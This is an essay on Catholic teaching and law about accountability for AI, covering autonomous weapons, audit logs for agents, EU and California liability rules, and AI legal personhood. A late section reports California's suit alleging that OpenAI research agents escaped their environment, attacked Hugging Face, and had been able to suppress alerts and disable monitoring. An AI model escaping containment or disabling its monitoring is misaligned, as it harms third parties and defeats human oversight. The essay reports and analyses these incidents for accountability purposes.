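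In paragraphs 199 and 200 of his encyclical, Leo XIV adds conditions for any use of AI in war. The people who design, train, authorise and use a weapon must answer for their decisions, and others must be able to identify and verify this chain of responsibility. Speed must never be the top priority when a decision is irreversible. Those who select targets must not confuse combatants with civilians. Investigators must be able to reconstruct how a decision was made, so that blame does not fall on "the machine". Lethal force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control".

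"Self-aware" control presumably means that the person knows he or she is deciding whether someone dies. That would exclude an officer who approves targets the way the caseworker approves recommendations. In 2024 the magazine *+972* quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said that a system called Lavender had marked suspected militants in Gaza, and that they often spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants. If the officers' account is right, the strikes failed the pope's test even though a human approved each one.

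It is less clear how far ahead a human may decide. A commander might pick a particular tank, or send a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a certain valley within the next hour. In the second case, the commander chooses the type of target, the place and the time, but the drone chooses the tank. The philosophers' idea of meaningful human control could allow this order if the commander understands the drone and knows there are no civilians in the valley. A strict reading of Francis's sentence would not allow it, because the drone would be choosing to kill the tank's crew.

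### Judgment, responsibility and the threshold for war

The two documents contain three arguments against such weapons. The first is that a decision to kill requires moral judgment, which machines lack. The second is that when a machine selects the target, people can evade responsibility for the death, or there may be nobody to hold responsible. The third is that war becomes more likely when killing is easier and more distant.

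The Vatican argues in paragraph 99 of the note that autonomous weapons make war "more viable", contrary to the principle that war is a last resort in legitimate self-defence. It also quotes Francis's observation that remote control has weakened people's sense of the devastation that weapons cause. Leo XIV warns in paragraph 183 that AI can reduce the enemy to a statistic, though he accepts that it can help to protect civilians.

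If a general accepted full legal responsibility for everything a weapon did, and perfect records let a court check every strike, the Church's responsibility argument would fail. Its judgment argument would still apply, because the machine would have selected the person who died without anyone considering whether to kill him. Its threshold argument would also apply, because the attacker's own soldiers would remain out of danger, and a government might still find it easier to attack than to negotiate.

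The threshold argument applies equally to cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, which also spare the attacker's soldiers, so it is not a reason to single out weapons that choose their targets. Cheap autonomous weapons might help a small country deter a larger one. Whether they make war more likely overall is a question of fact, and neither document offers much evidence on it.

### Sparrow's argument

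The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the responsibility argument its best-known form in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many troops. If a human pilot did this, a court could try him for a war crime. Sparrow considers whom the court could hold responsible when an AI system does it, and rules out each candidate.

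The programmers are not to blame if they warned the military that the system might attack the wrong people, because the military then accepted the risk. They are also not responsible for choices the system made based on its own experience, just as parents are not responsible for everything their adult children do.

Officers already answer for shells that land in the wrong place, so the commander seems a better candidate for blame. But the more freely a weapon picks its own targets, the less its choices follow from the commander's orders, and the less fair it is to blame the commander for them.

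The machine is the only remaining candidate for responsibility. Sparrow argues that people can hold someone responsible only if they can punish them, and that a thing that cannot suffer cannot be punished.

So nobody is responsible for the soldiers' deaths. Sparrow thinks a war is just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, because respect for the enemy requires at least this. He therefore concludes that using the weapon is wrong. He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape his commander's control but not mature enough to bear the responsibility himself.

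A Catholic should be careful with Sparrow's argument, because it works only if there are cases where no human is responsible. Leo XIV avoids this problem by warning about the risk of "abdicating responsibility", since people can abdicate only a responsibility they have.

The Catholic view of machines also weakens Sparrow's example. If the aircraft is not a moral agent, its bombing of the column was a complicated failure rather than a deliberate act like a pilot's. Missiles with hidden manufacturing faults also sometimes kill the wrong people without anyone being to blame, and few people conclude that nobody may use missiles.

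### Commanders and landmines

Military law has long dealt with officers whose troops act without orders. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

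This rule of command responsibility does not transfer easily to machines. It presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime, which a machine cannot do, so a prosecutor would have to charge the commander with launching an unlawful attack. The words "should have known" again mean that the harm must have been foreseeable. If tests had shown that the aircraft could not recognise a white flag, the commander who sent it is to blame. This supports Himmelreich's view of commanders. The first time the aircraft bombs a surrendering column, it may be nobody's fault, but after that every other commander has been warned, like the owner of the dangerous ox.

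Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest a way around this in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015). A sufficiently senior person could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the weapon does. Like the welfare director's promise, the agreement would not make the person guilty, but it might still do some good, because a general who takes responsibility for a weapon will probably want to know how well it works.

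Another reply to Sparrow uses the landmine, which The Catholic Spirit's *Vatican official* describes as the first autonomous weapon because it selects and attacks a target without human intervention. Nobody chooses who steps on a mine, yet people readily hold whoever laid it and whoever ordered it responsible for the death. Responsibility therefore does not require a human to pick each victim. The comparison is weaker for systems that learn, because a mine does only one thing and everyone knows what it is.

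Landmines are also a bad precedent for defenders of autonomous weapons. More than 120 states signed a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997, even though it was clear who was responsible for laying them. In a statement of 24 October 2025 about countries leaving that treaty, the Holy See objected that innocent civilians can set mines off, and it extended the same concern to all weapons without meaningful human control. This objection is about whom the weapons kill, so holding an officer responsible for each mine would not answer it.

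### Arkin's case for armed robots

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he points out that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of a target, even if the enemy destroys it while it waits. A frightened soldier may shoot first. A robot also does not want revenge for a dead friend, and it could watch the soldiers around it and report their crimes.

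Arkin's evidence about soldiers is hard to dismiss. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property.

Arkin's proposed design includes an "ethical governor", which compares each planned attack with rules drawn from the laws of war and blocks any attack that breaks them. Another component requires a human operator to explicitly accept responsibility before a mission. So Arkin has at least the outline of an answer to the responsibility argument too.

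The harder problem is the content of the rules. The law requires soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians, which sensors and software may come to do well. It also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Lives and bridges have no common unit, so somebody has to set the limit that the governor applies. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the Holy See submitted a working paper to the UN weapons talks in November 2026, arguing that both tasks require unique and irreplaceable human virtues. This argument is more convincing for weighing lives against military advantage than for distinguishing combatants from civilians.

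The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) disputes the claim that technology will make war less harmful to civilians, observing that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation instead. This is a fair warning against optimism, but it does not refute Arkin, since armies may have used the technology to strike more often, or taken less care to protect civilians than it allowed.

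Some Catholics who study security feel conflicted. *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI* (Albert, 2026) describes two parts of a person's identity that end up on opposite sides of "a moral and spiritual battlefield".

### If the machine would save civilian lives

The Catholic reply to Arkin is that obeying the law differs from making a moral judgment. The National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* quotes a Vatican diplomat who said in 2021 that the human capacity for moral judgment cannot be "replaced by, or programmed into, a machine".

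During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had an enemy soldier in his sights who was running along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. The laws of war allowed Orwell to shoot, but he didn't, because he had come to see the man as a fellow creature rather than a Fascist. Arkin's governor would have had no rule to stop the shot. Orwell's response is close to what Leo XIV means by recognising the other as a person, and a machine might never recognise anyone in this way even if it always obeyed the law.

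But Orwell's mercy is only one example of human judgment, and the soldiers in the Iraq survey were human too. Suppose that human crews carry out 1,000 strikes and kill 50 civilians by mistake, while autonomous weapons carrying out the same strikes would kill 30. The judgment argument could not then rest on the claim that machines make worse decisions. It would have to rest on the claim that people owe one another a human decision about who dies, even when 20 more civilians die as a result.

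Catholics accept that some acts are wrong whatever good they bring about (Catechism, paragraph 1756). It is less obvious that letting a machine choose a target is one of them. For more than a century, gunners have fired at people they could not see, and the Church has not taught that artillery is wrong in itself. A defender of the teaching can answer that the gunner still decides where and when to fire. I think this difference is real but small compared with the deaths of 20 civilians who would otherwise have lived.

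An army often doesn't have to choose between the crews and the machine. It could let the machine block an attack but never start one, which fits both Francis's sentence and Leo XIV's remark that AI models might set appropriate boundaries. Suppose each mistaken strike kills one civilian, and the crews would also make ten of the machine's 30 mistakes. If both must approve a strike, only those ten civilians die. If the crews grow lazy and approve whatever the machine approves, the number rises to 30, which is no worse than using the machine alone. Requiring both approvals also lets more enemy fighters escape, and some of them may go on to kill civilians.

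This arrangement fails when there is no time for a human decision or when the enemy has jammed the radio link. Some of these cases fall outside the ban that the Holy See wants, which covers weapons that target human beings or could be expected to kill people by accident. The ban would not cover a ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles over the open sea, but it would cover a drone that loses contact on its way to a group of soldiers. In that case, people may die because of the Vatican's rule.

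The threshold argument is stronger here, because it holds even if Arkin's figures are correct. If the new weapons are so convenient that the army carries out 2,000 strikes instead of 1,000, they kill 60 civilians, ten more than the human crews did. The advantage disappears at about 1,670 strikes. Wars could also start without anyone intending them. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes a warning in the working paper that the algorithms of opposing sides could interact and cause "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation".

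Arkin and the Vatican are closer on policy than their arguments suggest. In 2013 Arkin supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they had been shown to meet international standards. As long as nobody has shown that the weapons would save lives, both support waiting. They would disagree only after a successful test, when Arkin would allow the weapons and the Vatican would need the judgment argument to justify keeping the ban.

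### Who sets the limits

Leo XIV includes designers in the chain of responsibility, but they may have little say over how armies use their work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a California court had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation.

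The government's side deserves some sympathy, because voters can remove a government but not a company's directors, and Leo XIV himself objects to a few firms deciding which values count. But if designers cannot limit how a system is used, they can be held responsible only for how they built it and for the decision to sell it, and any limits on its use would have to come from law.

### The talks in Geneva

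Governments have discussed such a law for 12 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons through separate protocols. One protocol banned blinding lasers before they were widely used, and the ICRC treats that ban as a model for regulating autonomous weapons.

The Holy See has argued much the same throughout. At the previous review conference, in December 2021, its representative called for "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision" of weapons, according to Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021). The Holy See also proposed an international organisation for AI. WFIN's *Holy See urges ‘moratorium’ on development of autonomous killing weapons* quotes Archbishop Ettore Balestrero telling a later expert meeting that such weapons "cannot be considered as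 morally responsible entities". In February 2026 the Holy See told the UN's Conference on Disarmament that humanity had reached "a critical juncture", as Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reports.

By the summer of 2026 an expert group had a draft that combined prohibitions with regulations. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt or strengthen it, and the ICRC considered it a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. The group adopted a much weaker report in September.

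*Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Leo XIV appealed to the governments on 30 October for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. "Oversight" is a weaker word than the encyclical's "control", though he was writing a post on X, not a treaty. The Holy See's working paper for the November conference was more exact. According to InfoVaticana, it asked for an immediate moratorium and a binding treaty that would also regulate the autonomous weapons it did not ban. The paper kept to humanitarian law and left out Leo XIV's disputed statement, in paragraph 192 of the encyclical, that "just war" theory is outdated.

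The review conference ended early on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the CCW works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. To win over Russia and the United States, the majority gave up first the word "protocol" and then the commitment to binding rules. At about two in the morning, the draft still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were removed by half past three.

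States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding.

Governments that want a ban could negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. Russia and the United States could not veto such a treaty, but they would probably not join it. Leo XIV fears that the treaty banning nuclear weapons will remain largely symbolic because the major nuclear powers have not agreed to it. A ban without the main producers could still discourage other countries from buying autonomous weapons, but it would not put a human in control of the weapons that Russia and the United States build for themselves.

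## Traceable decisions and legal liability

The shift worker flagged by the welfare office's fraud system needs the kind of traceable record that Leo XIV demands for attacks in war. If the office can't show who chose the system's threshold and who approved his case, everyone he complains to can refer him to someone else.

### What an office has to record

A useful log of the shift worker's case would contain the data the system received, the score it produced, the threshold that day and the exact version of the model. This system keeps adjusting itself, so if the office saves only the latest version, an auditor who reruns the claim a month later may get a different score.

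The office also has to record what people decided. The caseworker logs in, so the system records her approval automatically. The decision to give her 300 claims a day may be recorded only in an old email, or not at all. Such a record is accurate but incomplete, and it leads an investigator to the person with the least power.

If an AI agent does some of the work, someone has to be able to tell whose agent it is. Leibo and colleagues call this "addressability". People have names and identity documents, and companies have registered offices, but an agent on rented servers may have nothing comparable. Leibo and colleagues suggest registering agents with a trusted authority or giving each one a cryptographic address.

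Even a complete record of who authorised what doesn't explain why the system acted as it did. In the payroll case, the office might prove that the director signed the contract in March, that the developer switched on continuous learning, and that the caseworker clicked "approve" at 2:06 pm. None of this explains why the network came to treat new payroll software as suspicious. An auditor might find the reason by changing one fact at a time and rerunning the claim, yet still not know who had allowed the system to keep learning. The claimant needs the record of authorisation to know whom to question, and that person needs the explanation to give much of an answer.

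Asking a language model why it did something is a poor substitute for tracing the decision, because its explanation is also generated text and may not match the process that produced the original answer.

### Auditing a group of agents

Programmers mostly keep logs to find bugs. In a legal dispute, such logs often can't establish who wrote an entry or whether someone deleted one. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a system for groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors whose owners may end up blaming one another. It works in seven steps:

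1. Each participant signs every message with a private digital key, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states what effect the message should have.
2. A recorder adds the messages to a log and seals it at regular intervals, so that anyone can detect later changes.
3. After something goes wrong, the operator defines the bad outcome, such as a robot arm coming too close to a worker. The software traces the listed messages backwards from there.
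4. It discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome.
5. It grades the remaining messages by how much the outcome depended on them.
6. It reruns the incident without each supposed cause, and reports the cause only if the bad outcome disappears or becomes clearly less likely.
7. For each participant, it reports whether there was a duty, whether the participant broke it, whether that made a difference, and how much harm followed.

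The grade in step 5 is 1/(*c* + *w*), where *c* is the number of messages that would have to change together to prevent the outcome and *w* is the number of others that must stay as they were for the test to work. If a robot needed two commands to move, removing either would have stopped it, so each command gets a grade of 1. If either command was enough by itself, stopping the robot would have required removing both, so each gets ½. The grades don't have to add up to 1, so Du and Chen avoid one of the doubtful assumptions in Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem. A message that nobody sent can also be a cause, as when a supervisor fails to order a halt.

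Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models solving school maths problems. They measured how far each method's grades were from the correct ones. The error was 0.159 for the version of Audita without the right answers, and 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit.

They also simulated more than 1,000 accidents, with structures based on 42 public reports of accidents involving robots, and Audita graded them without error. In 300 accidents where nobody was at fault, it blamed nobody. Language models acting as judges named someone every time, although they were free to answer "none", so an office that asks a chatbot who was to blame will probably be given a name even when nobody was at fault. When the messages in the log were unsigned, forged entries framed an innocent participant in all 450 attempts, but forgeries had no effect when the messages were signed.

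The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because Du and Chen derived the correct grades from the same theory of causation that Audita applies. They have not tested Audita on physical robots or commercial systems. Its advantage also depends on rerunning the incident. On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, it named the right agent 41% of the time, while the language-model judges were right 41% to 51% of the time. Computing time doubles with each additional possible cause, and about eight causes take a second. At that rate, 30 would take about seven weeks.

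Audita's biggest limitation for the welfare office is that it covers only what is in the log. If the director set the workload in a meeting, the director won't appear in the results. The results also depend on which duties the office has registered. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the duties, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. A caseworker who decides each claim within 96 seconds complies with a rule that sets that limit, but repeatedly breaks a rule that requires her to check every claim thoroughly. Whoever writes the rules therefore has a lot of influence over who gets the blame. Du and Chen sensibly offer Audita as evidence for human and legal judgment, not as a replacement for it.

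### European law on records

Du and Chen present Audita partly as a way to meet the record-keeping duty in the EU's AI Act, which they describe as already in force. The Act is in force, but the EU has postponed its record-keeping duty for high-risk systems and the human oversight duty in Article 14. Neither duty will apply to welfare systems until 2 December 2027.

Once the duty applies, providers will have to design high-risk systems to record events automatically (Article 12). Providers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, as will deployers, the organisations that use the systems (Articles 19 and 26). Deployers will also have to monitor the systems and, if they have reason to think one poses a risk, tell the provider and suspend its use.

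In paragraph 105 of his encyclical, Leo XIV includes monitoring decisions, identifying who must account for them, and justifying them in what he means by accountability. The AI Act does most for monitoring. It does less for identification, since an office must assign competent people to oversee the system but need not tell the shift worker their names. For justification, Article 86 entitles people to a clear explanation of the part AI played in certain important decisions about them, and of the main elements of those decisions. The explanation need not cover why the network produced a particular score, but it may be all an office can honestly give.

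The right to contest a decision comes mainly from an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Where that law permits decisions based solely on automated processing, people can usually demand human intervention and challenge the result. The welfare office might argue that its decision was not solely automated because a caseworker approved it. The EU's Court of Justice weakened this argument in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

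Six months is also a short time to keep evidence. If the shift worker spends seven months on an internal appeal, the log may be gone before he gets to court, unless another law requires the office to keep it.

### Who pays in Europe

The AI Act does not give victims compensation, so they have to seek it under liability law, which the EU has just changed. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that anyone was careless.

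Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. This requirement would usually make the lift manufacturer's excuse in Matthias's example much weaker, especially if the manufacturer still controlled the software.

Under the directive, a court must also presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses a court order to produce evidence. The court may presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the defect or link is likely.

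This would help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system, but it would do little for the shift worker. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not a purely financial loss such as a stopped benefit. It also has an exception for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time. Countries may remove this exception, but where they keep it, some victims will have no claim under the directive.

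In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped people who sue over carelessness. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A claimant who accuses the vendor of carelessness therefore has to rely on national law, and will often need records that the vendor holds.

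### California's ban on blaming the machine

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. The section bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". They may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability.

An analysis prepared for the California Legislature places the bill within ordinary injury law, which includes both negligence claims and strict liability claims such as those over defective products. AB 316 creates no new liability of its own, so whether a plaintiff must prove fault depends on the type of claim:

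| Law | When it applies | Must someone be at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logging and deployer duties | A provider or deployer fails to keep logs or monitor a system | No, though carelessness can affect the fine |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defective product causes injury, property damage or loss of private data | No |
| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | It would have applied to claims that someone's fault led AI to cause damage | Yes |
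| California's AB 316 | Someone sues over harm involving AI | Depends on the claim |

AB 316 puts the first of the Vatican's two claims into law, at least for civil cases, by barring defendants from naming the machine as the responsible party. It does not adopt the second claim, that some human is always responsible. The law firm Baker Botts, in a note that dates the law's effect from 1 January 2026, treats the second claim as following from the first. It writes that if computers cannot be accountable but make decisions anyway, accountability "shifts to those who built, modified, or deployed them". But a vendor that proves nobody could have foreseen the payroll error may still defeat a negligence claim, leaving no one accountable. The bill's author made a more careful claim in a statement from the Office of Assemblymember Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for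 AI harm* (2025), saying only that the bill would "help ensure" accountability.

### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of experimental AI agents got out of an OpenAI research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it days later.

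California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance. The state wants a court order against such practices, repayment of money people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000 in penalties. If it instead counted a million customers whom OpenAI had misled about safety, each would owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

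The California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and sometimes took destructive steps to finish a task. During experiments, it nevertheless removed protections that it builds into its public models. He also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

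Even though the models were unpredictable, OpenAI could have foreseen that agents might break into someone's computers without knowing whose or how, just as the owner of a dangerous ox can foresee that it might gore someone without knowing whom. The most important allegation is that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs. Ignoring them would mean it knew of the danger, while missing them would be careless at most, and perhaps not even that if the signs were faint and mixed up with thousands of false alarms.

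The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta as calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number's value as evidence depends on when the incidents happened. Any before July would have given OpenAI warning of the attack on Hugging Face. Later incidents can't show that the attack was foreseeable, though they make any future attack harder to excuse.

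The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had already sued in September over the same attack. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports the group's allegation that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness is close to what Aquinas called affected ignorance, and it is harder to prove than carelessness because it concerns what somebody was thinking. California's unfair competition law generally requires no proof of intent, so the state could win part of its case without showing that any individual was morally at fault.

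OpenAI replies that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct the problem. In the statement Smalley reproduces, the company says it has published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It adds that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", but it does not argue that the agents are responsible in its place.

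The point about other laboratories could help or hurt OpenAI. If they all had the same problem, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors. But once every laboratory has identified a danger, it is hard to call that danger unforeseeable. American courts have also long held that an entire industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 negligence case, the court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them at the time.

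The two sides also disagree about records. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim of transparency. According to Boone, Bonta also says OpenAI itself disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can switch off the monitoring, a gap in the log proves very little, which is a good argument for keeping records where the agents cannot reach them.

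Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's AI safety law did not cover the attack. That may be why California is relying on general business and nuisance laws. Some US senators propose going further, with both civil and criminal liability for companies that make or use advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

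### Should an AI system be a legal person?

California's complaint names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 placeholders for defendants whom the state may identify later. It names no human defendant. The state can sue the two organisations because the law treats each as a person that can own property, make contracts and pay damages.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider eventually making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Commission did not propose such a law. COMECE, which represents the Catholic bishops' conferences of the EU, rejected the idea in 2019. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have since passed laws denying AI legal personhood.

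Calling software a legal person would make it easier for people to blame the software. This is a stronger Catholic objection than simply saying that a legal person must be human, because the Church's own canon law recognises "juridic persons". Every parish is one, and it has rights and duties although it has no conscience.

Leibo and colleagues defend AI personhood as a practical tool. They think societies can separate the rights and duties that usually come with personhood and give an AI system only the useful ones. For example, an AI system could be open to lawsuits without having a vote. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can "arrest" a ship. If the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, the victim can sue the ship itself, and the court can sell it to pay the claim. Similarly, a court could seize an AI agent's money or stop its software from running. This could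 help when an agent outlives its owner, since there may be nobody else to sue.

The Vatican could accept this part of the proposal without giving up its view of moral agency, because nobody thinks an arrested ship has done wrong. It could not accept Leibo and colleagues' underlying theory that communities confer all personhood, including moral personhood. In Catholic teaching, human dignity comes from God, so no community can grant it or take it away. The comparison with ships also has a practical weakness, because a ship is worth money and can't be in two ports at once, while an AI agent may own nothing and have copies running in several countries.

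Corporate personhood shows that the law can give duties to something without a mind, and that it helps victims to have a single defendant with assets. But a company acts through people. Its directors have legal duties, and courts can sometimes hold them personally liable. They can also feel ashamed of what the company did and change how it operates. An AI agent has no directors unless the law requires someone to take that role, and then the victim could usually sue that person directly.

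Companies also exist partly to protect their owners from the company's debts. Suppose a developer sets up an agent as a legal person with $50,000, and the agent causes $2 million of damage. If the victims can sue only the agent, they recover 2.5% of their loss, while the developer keeps whatever the agent earned for it earlier. Personhood would then bring back the excuse that AB 316 abolished, because the developer could say that another person had caused the harm.

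Lawmakers could require each agent to hold more money, but they could also require developers to buy insurance, as many countries require of drivers, without making agents legal persons. They could also require hosting companies to shut down any agent that no longer has an identifiable operator, such as one that has outlived its owner. That would fit the Vatican's demand better than personhood, because it would stop the agent once no one was left to answer for it.
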